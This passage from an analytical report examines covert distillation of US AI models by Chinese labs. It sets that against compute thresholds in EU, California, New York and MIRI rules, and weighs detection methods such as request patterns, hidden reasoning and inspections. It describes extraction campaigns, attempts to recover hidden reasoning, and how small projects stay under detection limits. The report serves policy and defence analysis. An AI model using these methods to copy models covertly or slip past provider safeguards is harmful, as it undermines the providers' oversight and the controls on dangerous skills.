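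Fu and colleagues needed at least 181,000 attempts to collect their 13,000 runs. At the same 19 requests each, those attempts come to about 3.4 million requests, the same as Moonshot's February count. Shen and colleagues' whole collection took about 2.5 million. A campaign of a few million exchanges is therefore about the size of a well-funded research project on one skill. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would make almost 8 million runs, more than 60 times the number of attempts used to build Scale-SWE, the largest set of software runs in the experiments.

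The published experiments support Anthropic's claim that fewer exchanges than these already bring significant gains, even if the comparison is with the smaller campaigns. SWE-smith's student trained on 500 runs needed at most 75,000 requests, about a fifth of Xiaomi's count. But that student started out weak, and results are mixed for students that were already capable agents. Lbath and colleagues' largest student improved, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did not. Anthropic doesn't name a student model, so it is unclear whether its claim would hold for a model like Qwen 3.7.

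The size of these campaigns is weak evidence of how much data any one skill needs, because the companies had reasons to collect far more than the minimum. In the software experiments, each doubling of the data added a few more points, so a company trying to match the best closed models would want as much data as it could get. Each company also wanted several skills, and Alibaba was collecting data for three generations of models.

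The counts also include only the campaigns that Anthropic noticed. The two smallest had 150,000 and 400,000 exchanges, so Anthropic can find campaigns of that size at least some of the time. It found them partly by their pattern and by who was behind them. A project like SWE-Gym, with about 115,000 requests, would have been smaller than either. The list has no projects like that, which could mean that none existed or that Anthropic missed them.

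### How Anthropic identified the companies

In February, Anthropic said it had linked each campaign to a company with high confidence by matching internet addresses, account records and technical infrastructure, in some cases with help from other companies that had seen the same activity. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff, and found that MiniMax's activity fitted the company's published product plans.

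This evidence is fairly specific about who sent the requests, if Anthropic describes it accurately. Anthropic has not published the records, so outsiders cannot check its count of the exchanges or how many it attributed to a company by inference. Anthropic also did not measure how much Claude's outputs improved any Qwen or Kimi model.

Anthropic has a stake in how people read the figures, because it competes with the companies it accuses and used the campaigns in its February post to argue for US export controls on advanced chips. It sent the June letter to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee the day before a hearing. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* reports that Anthropic asked Congress to make it easier for US laboratories to share information about threats, close loopholes in the chip rules and penalise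 the Chinese laboratories. The article adds that music publishers are suing Anthropic for training Claude on their lyrics without a licence, which Anthropic defends as fair use.

Other US companies have made similar complaints, so Anthropic is less likely to have invented the problem. OpenAI said in January 2025 that DeepSeek might have used its data without permission. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to share information about distillation attempts, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Music Business Worldwide.

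### The joint advisory

The US government made its own accusations in September 2026, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the NSA, the FBI and CISA, which handles the government's civilian cyber defence. The agencies say that six Chinese companies extracted data from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy.

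| Company | Period | Skills the agencies name |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | late 2024 to mid-2025 | legal work, rule-driven tasks, writing, question answering, agent functions |
| Moonshot | since mid-2025 | software engineering, mathematics |
| Alibaba | late 2025 | software engineering, customer-service dialogue, creating images and characters |
| MiniMax | late 2025 | reasoning, software engineering |
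| StepFun | late 2025 to early 2026 | coding, agent functions |
| Zhipu | by mid-2026 | reasoning |

Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the entry for Zhipu lists GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as the teachers. The unnamed laboratory in Anthropic's account of the cyber campaign may therefore be OpenAI, but this is a guess, since the agencies connect the GPT-5.5 data with reasoning and do not mention security.

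Some skills in this table, such as legal work and customer-service dialogue, are narrower than those in Anthropic's counts and close to what a developer building a single commercial product might want. The agencies' list shows that companies target such skills, but it gives no number of exchanges for any of them, so it doesn't show how little data each skill took.

The advisory adds little to Anthropic's figures. Its total of billions of tokens and millions of requests covers several US companies over nearly two years. This total is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's count of about 190 million exchanges from a few months of 2026, which would contain about 170 billion tokens at SWE-Gym's average of roughly 900 new tokens per exchange. The agencies may have worded their total loosely or relied on older or partial information.

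The two accounts also mostly describe different periods. For example, the agencies date Alibaba's distillation to late 2025, while Anthropic's count begins in May 2026. Both accounts say that the same five companies distilled US models. The agencies also name StepFun and leave out Xiaomi and SenseTime, which Anthropic names. They neither confirm nor contradict most of Anthropic's numbers.

### Errors in the advisory's list of models

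NSA, CISA and FBI say DeepSeek distilled twelve US models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train its R1 and V3 models. At least three of the twelve came out after that period. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 came out the same month, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out at the end of September.

The claim about R1 has a similar problem. The agencies themselves date R1's release to early 2025, and at least eight of the twelve models came out later, so those models cannot have helped to train the original R1. DeepSeek released updated versions of R1 and V3 later in 2025, and the agencies may have meant those, although they do not say so.

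The list for Moonshot also has oddities. It includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that anyone may download, and it counts "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" and its nickname, "Nano Banana", as two models.

A more important disagreement is whether Moonshot distilled Fable. The agencies say that Moonshot took "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train Kimi K3, the strongest open-weight model in the cyber tests. Anthropic says Moonshot's requests went overwhelmingly to Opus models, and its account of Moonshot does not mention Fable. Anthropic also says that only one of its distillation cases involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class, and that case appears to be Zhipu's. The agencies may have evidence that Anthropic lacked or chose not to publish. Otherwise, one of the two accounts is wrong about Kimi K3's teacher model.

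The wrong dates look more like careless editing than invention, and intelligence agencies can seldom publish their sources. Still, the errors make the advisory weak evidence for any specific claim about which skill was distilled from which model. The agencies' broader claim, that these companies distilled US models on a large scale, is better supported because several US companies have reported the same thing.

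The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. The software experiments suggest that such data can be cheap, since SWE-smith's full set of teacher runs cost at most $35,812. We can't calculate a corrected figure without knowing how much distilled data DeepSeek collected for R1 and V3.

### Replies from China and doubts elsewhere

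Chinese officials have rejected the accusations in general terms. In April, the Chinese embassy called the White House's claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. In July, Liu Bin, an assistant foreign minister, told a conference in Shanghai that some countries' talk of distillation was misleading. The Chinese companies had not yet responded officially, according to *В Китае отвергли обвинения в незаконной дистилляции ИИ-технологий* (Воробьева, 2026), a Russian summary of a Bloomberg report.

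On 9 September, China's Commerce Ministry called the joint advisory's allegations groundless and without legal basis, and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acted against Chinese companies. It also defended distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times). Anthropic published its September report a day later (Caixin, 2026, *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练*), so the ministry's denial did not address the new counts.

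The ministry's defence does not settle what happened. Anthropic acknowledges that distillation is common, but complains that the companies took outputs in secret, through fraudulent accounts and against its terms. A company could answer that complaint by explaining where its training data came from. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in June, and had not responded to the Global Times when *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) was published.

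Chen and Zhang quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who says the accusations come from American anxiety about losing technological dominance and are meant to "kick away the ladder" for Chinese competitors. He questions Anthropic's motives but does not dispute any particular number. Anthropic accused SenseTime less than three months later.

Some Western commentators have doubts too. In its coverage of the February post, Fortune (2026) asked where the line falls between such campaigns and standard industry practice. This is hard to answer because Anthropic's own cases range from large-scale collection of Claude's reasoning to help with ordinary engineering. ASIS, an association of security professionals, quotes an analyst named Qian as saying that beliefs about China's AI rise increasingly shape US policy "whether fully substantiated or not". The Trump administration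 already plans to share information about distillation with US companies and is looking for ways to hold foreign actors accountable.

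## Compute thresholds applied to the cases

Anthropic measures distillation in exchanges, but the laws and draft treaties that limit AI by volume are based on the FLOP that went into a model. Testing the second premise, that the data for a narrow skill falls below such limits, therefore requires identifying which compute each rule covers and converting the exchanges into FLOP.

### What the European Union counts

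The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, according to *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. The developer must then notify the European Commission and take steps to keep the model safe and secure. A lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, is one criterion for whether a model counts as general-purpose at all. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as the compute that developers typically use to train a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset.

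Under guidelines the European Commission (2025) published in July, developers count compute differently for the two thresholds. For the lower one, a developer counts only the compute that directly changes the model's parameters, which excludes the teacher's compute. For the 10²⁵ threshold, the developer counts all the compute that contributed to the model's abilities, including the compute for generating synthetic data, even data it discards. In the Commission's example, a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. By that rule, all 6,048 of SWE-Gym's runs count, although the student learned from only 491. The guidelines make no exception for data from another company's model.

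The guidelines do exempt the compute that trained the teacher and the compute used to generate publicly accessible data, since such data may be impossible to tell apart from the rest of the public internet. Yang and colleagues published SWE-smith's runs, so a company that downloaded them to train its own model would not have to count the compute for Claude's 17,906 attempts. Training a separate model to score answers is also exempt, but the guidelines do not mention running one, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek would have to count the compute for Claude's grading. The general rule suggests that it would.

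A developer who starts from an existing model must also count the compute used to train it. A student built on a 32-billion-parameter model pretrained on ten trillion tokens starts at about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth of the 10²⁵ threshold. However, as a rule of thumb, the guidelines treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the new provider only if the modification used more than a third as much compute as the original training. Even then, the company's duties usually cover only the modification, unless the original model already counted as a systemic risk.

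### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the law firm Orrick's guide, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification of the model. The list does not include generating synthetic data. The computation a teacher model uses to generate that data changes no parameters in the student, so it probably does not count, although a regulator could argue that it is part of the training.

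Among these laws, only New York's RAISE Act has singled out distillation, and only in its original version. That version covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of compute, and any model distilled from one of them using more than $5 million of compute. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) gives the definition of "knowledge distillation" as a supervised learning technique that uses a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities. The phrase "or its output" would have covered the experiments described so far, none of which needed access to the teacher's parameters.

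The final law does not include that clause. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, as published by the New York State Senate, replaces the whole original article. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the new text follows California's definition of a frontier model and drops both the distillation clause and the $100 million condition. The new text also limits the law to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

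The clause would have missed narrow projects anyway, because its $5 million floor was a volume threshold. SWE-smith spent at most $35,812 on its teacher. Fu and colleagues, who had the most expensive software dataset among the experiments, spent about $1.5 million on building tasks and collecting runs. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would have cost $4 million to $8 million, close to the floor, at the price per request implied by SWE-Gym's and SWE-smith's budgets. The law would also have had to count fees paid to a teacher's owner as compute costs, which the definition leaves open.

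### The limits in MIRI's draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a US non-profit that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. Its researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set much lower limits than any existing law:

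- a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP
- a ban on post-training above 10²³ FLOP, which covers any further training of models that already exist when the agreement begins
- monitoring of all training runs above 10²² FLOP

The 10²³ ban exists because people have already released the weights of many powerful models. Nobody can stop people from using these models, but according to the draft, inspectors could stop people from making large changes to them. All the students in the earlier experiments would count as existing models under this rule.

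Runs below 10²² FLOP have no oversight. A run above that threshold needs approval from US and Chinese inspectors, who are physically present and see the training code and data, and it may use only methods on an approved list. A company fine-tuning on millions of Claude's answers at this scale would therefore have to show those answers to the inspectors, who could ask where they came from.

The draft defines a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters. Generating data with a teacher model does not optimise any parameters, so it does not count towards any of the three limits. The draft also permits running existing models. Scher and colleagues chose to control training because controlling how models are used would have to be more invasive.

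They also treat narrow AI more leniently. The draft allows exemptions for activities that its technical body judges safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, and it encourages research on specific applications if that research does not advance general abilities. This makes sense for an agreement meant to prevent superintelligence rather than models that can only find security flaws, although they also expect a halt to reduce misuse.

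Other proposals cover post-training even less. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements or ways of verifying them. Four set compute thresholds, with outright bans starting at 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, depending on the proposal. Only MIRI's draft gives a number for post-training.

### Converting the cases into FLOP

The table multiplies requests by tokens per request and uses the usual rules of two FLOP per active parameter per token for generation and six for fine-tuning. It assumes the teacher has 100 billion to 1 trillion active parameters. This is probably too high for CTF-Dojo, because DeepSeek-V3, one of its teachers, has about 37 billion.

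The table assumes 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per request. SWE-Gym's runs averaged about 900 tokens per request with caching and about 9,000 without. Together, the two assumptions give a range of 2 × 10¹⁴ to 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per request.

In all three experiments the student had 32 billion parameters, and the table assumes it was fine-tuned with five passes over the kept runs. For Alibaba, the table assumes a student with 10¹¹ to 10¹² active parameters, trained in one pass on 1,000 tokens from every exchange.

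| Case | Requests | Generation (FLOP) | Fine-tuning (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | about 115,000 | 2 × 10¹⁹ to 2 × 10²¹ | 9 × 10¹⁸ |
| SWE-smith, full set | at most 1.34 million | 3 × 10²⁰ to 3 × 10²² | 1 × 10²⁰ |
| CTF-Dojo | at most 316,000 | 6 × 10¹⁹ to 6 × 10²¹ | 1 × 10¹⁹ |
| Alibaba, May–July 2026 | 151 million | 3 × 10²² to 3 × 10²⁴ | 9 × 10²² to 9 × 10²³ |

The figures for SWE-smith and CTF-Dojo are high because they assume each project made as many requests as it could have. Alibaba's fine-tuning figure is the least certain because nobody outside the company knows how many exchanges it kept or which student models it trained on them.

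### The cases beside the limits

The next table shows the compute each rule would count. It leaves out the student's pretraining, which is the same whether or not the developer distils anything.

| Rule, and the compute it counts | Limit | SWE-Gym | SWE-smith | CTF-Dojo | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, systemic risk: generation and fine-tuning | 10²⁵ | 3 × 10¹⁹ to 2 × 10²¹ | 4 × 10²⁰ to 3 × 10²² | 8 × 10¹⁹ to 6 × 10²¹ | 1 × 10²³ to 4 × 10²⁴ |
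| California and New York: fine-tuning | 10²⁶ | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 1 × 10²⁰ | 1 × 10¹⁹ | 9 × 10²² to 9 × 10²³ |
| MIRI's ban on post-training: fine-tuning | 10²³ | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 1 × 10²⁰ | 1 × 10¹⁹ | 9 × 10²² to 9 × 10²³ |
| MIRI's monitoring: fine-tuning | 10²² | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 1 × 10²⁰ | 1 × 10¹⁹ | 9 × 10²² to 9 × 10²³ |

The second premise holds for the three narrow projects under every rule. SWE-smith's fine-tuning comes closest to a limit, at about 1% of MIRI's monitoring threshold.

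Alibaba's much broader campaign also falls below the limits in existing law. It comes to between 1% and 40% of the EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations and less than 1% of the American threshold of 10²⁶. A developer can therefore distill a broad range of skills and still stay below these limits.

Narrowness does matter for MIRI's lower limits, because at those levels the size of the dataset determines whether inspectors see the training. Alibaba's fine-tuning would be 9 to 90 times over the monitoring threshold and could break the ban on post-training. A single skill can still take a lot of data. Moshkov and colleagues kept 3.2 million mathematics solutions, about 23 billion tokens, and a 32-billion-parameter student would exceed the monitoring threshold on its third pass over them.

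How narrow the distilled skill is matters most for alarms based on request counts. Alibaba made about 1,300 times as many requests as SWE-Gym, and at its average pace it would have reached SWE-Gym's total in under two hours. Neither the laws above nor MIRI's draft sets a limit on the number of requests, so any such limit comes from the provider.

### Checking the result for Alibaba

The conclusion about the EU limit depends mostly on Alibaba's tokens per exchange, which Anthropic did not publish. Generation alone reaches 10²⁵ FLOP at about 33,000 tokens per exchange if the teacher has a trillion active parameters, or 330,000 if it has 100 billion.

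Agents can send requests that long. Epoch AI's two examples have 25,000 and 128,000 tokens of input. With the shorter input and the trillion-parameter teacher, Alibaba's campaign comes to 8 × 10²⁴, just under the limit. With the longer input, it comes to 4 × 10²⁵, four times the limit, before counting the compute used for attention.

These high figures assume that the provider does no caching. The Commission counts forward passes, and cached tokens don't require new ones. The rough totals in the US agencies' joint advisory also suggest only about 1,000 tokens per exchange. Alibaba's generation compute was therefore probably below 10²⁵, but nobody can be sure without the token counts.

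The student's pretraining also counts towards the EU limit. Pretraining a student with 100 billion active parameters on ten trillion tokens of text takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The highest estimate for Alibaba's generation, plus the fine-tuning, brings the total to 9 × 10²⁴, just below the EU limit. A student with a trillion active parameters passes the limit in pretraining alone, after fewer than two trillion tokens. A campaign like Alibaba's could therefore push a student over the limit only if pretraining had already brought it close. For the 32-billion-parameter students in the experiments, even SWE-smith's highest estimate adds less than 2% to the pretraining compute.

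### Counting the teacher's compute towards the student

One proposed fix is to count some of the teacher's compute as the student's. The EU already counts the compute used to generate training data, but the table shows that this makes little difference. The rule is also hard to follow when the teacher is a closed model. The Commission asks developers for an estimate that in their best judgement is accurate to within 30%, but a developer distilling Claude does not know how many parameters Claude has. That uncertainty alone makes the estimates above differ by a factor of ten.

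Counting the compute used to generate training data is still useful when companies generate it with their own models, since they know the models' size. This practice may become a larger share of development. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a GovAI technical report, considers whether companies might use much more compute to run models during training. One outcome it describes is a form of recursive self-improvement in which a model repeatedly learns from the results of its own longer computation.

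A stronger version would also count the compute that trained the teacher, because a student can acquire abilities that took far more compute to develop than its own training used. The original RAISE Act was similar, since a student could become a frontier model by being distilled from one. Counting the teacher's compute would cover some narrow projects. For example, the s1 student was fine-tuned for about $14 on 1,000 examples by Gemini, but all the compute used to train Gemini would count towards s1's total.

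The main objection to counting all of the teacher's compute is that it can greatly overstate the student's abilities, as it would for s1, which did not gain most of what Gemini can do. A rule could count only a fraction of that compute, but the experiments do not suggest what the fraction should be. Shen and colleagues found that a stronger teacher hardly helped a student trained on 16,000 runs, and the same examples can help one student far more than another.

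Such a rule would also affect much ordinary research. Toner (2026), in written testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, says that academics and other researchers commonly distil models from the major companies, and that this is largely seen as legitimate if they are not trying to build a commercial competitor. Model outputs are also spread across the internet, so nearly every new model learns from some by accident. A minimum amount would exempt these cases, as New York's $5 million floor did, but it would again exempt the narrow projects too.

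The repair would not cover students of open-weight teachers that took less compute to train. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Adding the pretraining compute of CTF-Dojo's student gives about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half the EU limit. CTF-Dojo's other teacher, Qwen3-Coder, would add more, but its training compute may not be public. The rule would therefore apply mainly to students of the largest closed models, whose owners can already see the requests.

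### A lower limit for post-training

Regulators could instead set a separate, lower limit on training that changes an existing model. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, had such a limit. It would have covered a model made by fine-tuning a regulated one using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. That is more than 30 times the highest estimate for Alibaba's fine-tuning. Experts disagree on whether thresholds should count post-training at all, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposed treaties.

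MIRI's limit of 10²³ operations is 300 times lower and would probably affect a company like Alibaba, but the limit would have to be about 10²⁰ to cover SWE-smith's student model. On MIRI's assumptions, 16 Nvidia H100 chips perform 10²² operations in 7.3 days. A single chip would therefore perform 10²⁰ in about 28 hours, which would cost $56 at $2 an hour. The same chip could do SWE-Gym's fine-tuning in less than three hours.

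A limit this low would cover large numbers of students, hobbyists and small companies, and governments could not enforce it. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to find data centres with 10,000 chips fairly easily, but think finding those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. They set the monitoring threshold at 10²² partly so that hobbyists would not break the rules by accident.

Even a workable limit would weaken over time. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by about a factor of three each year, and MIRI thinks the recent pace is faster. At a factor of three, 10²³ FLOP could produce two years from now what takes nearly 10²⁴ today. The estimate comes from pretraining, and MIRI acknowledges that the effect of post-training compute is much less certain.

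A training limit also doesn't count compute that the developer uses after training, such as for the repeated attempts that raised the SWE-Gym student's score. The GovAI report warns that rapid growth in this use of compute could undermine rules based on training compute.

### Rules on what the student can do

The remaining proposal is to regulate models by their abilities, which MIRI's researchers would prefer in principle. They chose compute because a developer can estimate it before training. Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities that early, and a dangerous enough model may be impossible to contain once it is trained.

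This argument is much weaker for a narrow student. A 32-billion-parameter model that has learned to find security flaws will not escape human control as a superintelligence might. Its developer can test it after training and before release, and compare it with the model it started from. A limit based on such tests would also have given sensible results for the experiments above, since it would not have restricted the security students of 2025, which were weaker than the best open-weight models of 2026. It could also catch a small student with a dangerous skill, which a compute limit would miss.

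The difficulty is deciding which models to test. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes compute thresholds as an "initial filter" for finding models that may be risky, and notes that some researchers want to combine compute with other measures. A narrowly distilled student falls below the threshold, so nobody would test it unless something else triggered the test. Releasing the weights could be that trigger, since the developer cannot withdraw them afterwards, but this would not cover students trained for private use.

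The European Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk even if it took less than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, but the model's abilities must match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. A student that equals its teacher at one skill and trails it at everything else would probably not qualify. New York's $500 million revenue condition would also exclude most small developers, whatever their models can do.

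Any rule based on a model's abilities needs tests and passing scores that developers cannot adjust. OpenAI judged gpt-oss-120b against biology thresholds that it did not publish, and METR could not settle the question from outside. OpenAI also found serious faults in a software repair benchmark that laboratories had relied on for years. A legal limit in FLOP leaves developers less room for argument, which is one reason legislators keep using it even though it is a poor guide to the abilities of a student model trained on a few hundred runs.

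## Signs of targeted distillation other than volume

No existing or proposed compute limit would cover the narrow distillation projects in the experiments, so detecting them requires other signs. Providers can look at who their customers are and what they ask for, and can restrict a model's most dangerous functions to people they know. Once the student model exists, someone can test it, and an international agreement could let inspectors examine the developer's records.

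### Patterns in the requests

Anthropic watches for requests that concentrate on a few areas, repeat the same structure and would make valuable training data. Its example is a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and back up its conclusions with complete reasoning. One such request is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow capability, look like distillation.

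A developer who wants one skill has to make similar requests repeatedly, which should make the project easier to spot. But the experiments sent far fewer requests than most of the campaigns, and some sent none to a closed model.

| Project | Companies that could see the teacher's requests | Requests | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | OpenAI and Anthropic | about 115,000 | 6,048 runs of software repair |
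| SWE-smith, full set | Anthropic | at most 1.34 million | 17,906 attempts at 8,686 repairs |
| s1 | Google | 59,029 | exam-style questions, mostly mathematics |
| CyberForge, taught by GPT-5.4-mini | OpenAI | about 36,000, plus failed attempts | repairs of planted security flaws |
| CTF-Dojo | none | – | competition challenges |

A few thousand agent runs would probably not stand out by their content. SWE-Gym's runs all used OpenHands, as do many ordinary customers' requests. A company whose agent works through a backlog of bugs, or a researcher who tests a new model on a benchmark, can produce thousands of similar runs. SWE-smith's runs were more distinctive because they covered the same 128 projects and often attempted the same bug more than once. Google could have recognised the public collections that supplied most of the s1 questions, but people also use such collections to test models.

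The smallest suspicious activity Anthropic describes is a trial of just over 12,000 requests, in which one laboratory looked for ways to make Claude reveal its reasoning. That is about a tenth of SWE-Gym's total. But ordinary customers seldom make such requests, and a larger campaign followed, so Anthropic may have found the trial only by looking back.

Other signs come from the accounts sending the requests. In the February campaigns, DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic and shared payment methods. Anthropic now looks for accounts linked to resale services, traces them to an organisation and can require proof of identity. These checks could expose even a small project by a company that isn't allowed to use Claude. They would not have flagged the research teams, who had no need to hide who they were.

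Looking harder for small distillation projects also produces more false alarms. Suppose a provider has a million customers, ten of whom are copying a dangerous skill. A check that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one legitimate customer in a thousand would flag about 1,000 legitimate customers along with the nine. This invented example shows why a provider would hesitate to ban accounts based only on the pattern of their requests.

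According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, Anthropic says that new safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by roughly 90% to 99%, and that it often bans accounts within two hours of a campaign starting. That is a large reduction for a campaign that would otherwise last months, but at Alibaba's average pace, two hours would still yield about 137,000 exchanges, more than SWE-Gym used.

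OpenAI may have taken longer in one case. Its report *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, dated 30 September 2026, described activity that went back to the first week of July. IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI connected more than 15,000 users to the activity and attributed a core group to people linked to Moonshot, which has previously denied developing its models through distillation.

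When a project uses several teachers, as Zhipu's did, each provider also sees only its own part. NSA, CISA and FBI describe using several teachers as a common feature of the Chinese campaigns. OpenAI shares technical signs of distillation with other providers, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*, which could help to connect the parts.

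### Limits on what a model gives out

Anthropic has seen no attempt to distill Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public cannot use. This suggests that restricting access works, although a small attempt by an approved user could look like normal use. But Zhipu's switch away from Fable suggests that one company can protect a skill by restricting access only if other companies with comparable models do the same. Anonymous sources cited by IBTimes UK describe a similar shift from Anthropic's models to OpenAI's, but nobody has published evidence confirming it.

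Zhipu's campaign is the only reported one that these limits clearly affected. They would not have affected SWE-Gym, SWE-smith or s1, which collected nothing sensitive. CyberForge collected fixes for security flaws, which a filter that blocks attacks should allow because defenders need them.

Harmless requests may still help a student model learn to carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, describes an internal study of this risk. The company trained copies of one pretrained model on a teacher's coding and defensive security work. It trained some copies on the teacher's exact reasoning and others on what a user normally sees: the final answers, summaries of the reasoning, and the teacher's use of tools.

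After fine-tuning, the students that saw the exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity benchmarks. After further reinforcement learning, they did better only at the highest level of computation tested, while the other students did better with less, according to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*. Hiding the reasoning therefore seems to reduce what a student learns without reliably preventing it. The reduction was larger when Shen and colleagues deleted the reasoning from their software runs entirely.

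Both companies now show users summaries of the reasoning and protect the full version. OpenAI reports that, in its own tests, automated attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning in the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to Asianet Newsable.

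Hiding a model's written-out reasoning works as a protection from a customer's first request, whatever the volume or subject. It would have stopped s1 in its original form, because the student learned from Gemini's reasoning. It would have mattered less for SWE-Gym and SWE-smith, whose agent runs consisted largely of commands and their results, which customers have to see for the agent to be useful.

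Hiding reasoning traces also harms legitimate users, the developer O’Shei (2026) argues in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, because customers pay for the reasoning and need it to supervise agents. He writes that the reasoning is often the first sign that an agent has gone wrong, so hiding it lets a faulty process run longer. This is one developer's judgement, not a measurement, but the harm is plausible for anyone who leaves agents running unattended.

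Restricted access puts a different burden on users. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because people setting up fraudulent accounts used those routes most often. The extra checks fall on students, defenders and small companies, some of whom have good reason to want the strongest functions. In return, the provider knows who its users are and what they said they needed the model for. It could more easily question several thousand attempts at similar security challenges if they came from an approved user who had applied for access to test one company's network.

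### Tests of the finished student

A test measures what the student can do, regardless of where the skill came from, so it could catch a student that learned to attack from harmless data. It would have flagged few or none of the students in the experiments, since even the security students were weaker than the open-weight models of 2026. It would be more likely to flag Zhipu's GLM-5.3.

The test has to cover the skill that the developer copied. SWE-smith's student improved greatly only in Python, so a tester who chose Java, Go and Rust would have concluded that the training did almost nothing. A student with one dangerous speciality could likewise pass a general safety test, so testers would need to compare it with its starting model across many narrow subjects.

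Testing an agent with a single attempt at each problem can also understate the risk, since the agent may do much better with repeated attempts, as SWE-Gym's did. Users can run extra attempts after the test is over, so a tester who wants the worst case has to allow for them, and for a better scaffold than the one the developer supplied.

Tests rarely establish where a skill came from. Similar outputs alone do not prove that one company trained on another's answers, as IBTimes UK points out about the Astra allegations. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that tests of public products cannot reveal a model's training history. For example, if a model helps with misuse, its answers may not show whether someone removed its safeguards through fine-tuning or they were too weak from the start.

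These tests also miss models that nobody releases. Baker and colleagues give the example of an AI system that a state or company uses only for cyber attacks. Pattern checks can work earlier. Anthropic detected MiniMax's February campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training.

### What inspectors could learn about inference

Under an international agreement, inspectors might examine inference (running trained models) as well as training. Baker and colleagues describe in a RAND working paper how one country could check another's compliance. Companies would declare their models, training code, training data, and the prompts they gave their models and the answers they received. Inspectors would then check whether the declarations were accurate and complete.

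To check inference, inspectors would rerun a random sample of the declared prompts on the declared model and compare the answers. Computer chips often introduce small differences between runs, but Baker and colleagues identify six causes and a remedy for each, so exact repetition looks feasible. A match supports the claim that this model gave these answers. A separate test would check whether the prompts and answers follow the rules, for example by looking for prohibited biological data.

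None of this directly shows why the company ran the model. A log in which a teacher solves hundreds of capture-the-flag challenges could come from distillation, an evaluation of the teacher, or a course for security staff. The best evidence would come from comparing the inference records with the training records. Baker and colleagues suggest that a company could show where its training data came from and, for synthetic data, produce the program that generated it. An inspector who found the teacher's successful runs in another model's training set would then know that they were used for distillation.

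Privacy limits how much of this evidence inspectors could have. Prompts may contain medical records or state secrets, and some AI companies offer customers an option under which they keep no data. Baker and colleagues propose several compromises:

- delete the records after a short period, perhaps days
- leave larger customers to store their own records
- let small customers simply declare that their data complies
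- keep only a random sample.

Storing the data would add about 0.01% or less to the cost of inference, so the obstacle is confidentiality. Inspectors might not read the logs even if they were complete. The tests could run on computers that both sides had secured, which would release little more than a pass or a fail. Inspectors would mostly get answers to questions they had chosen in advance. Baker and colleagues say people could also explore the data more freely, but that this would be harder to keep confidential.

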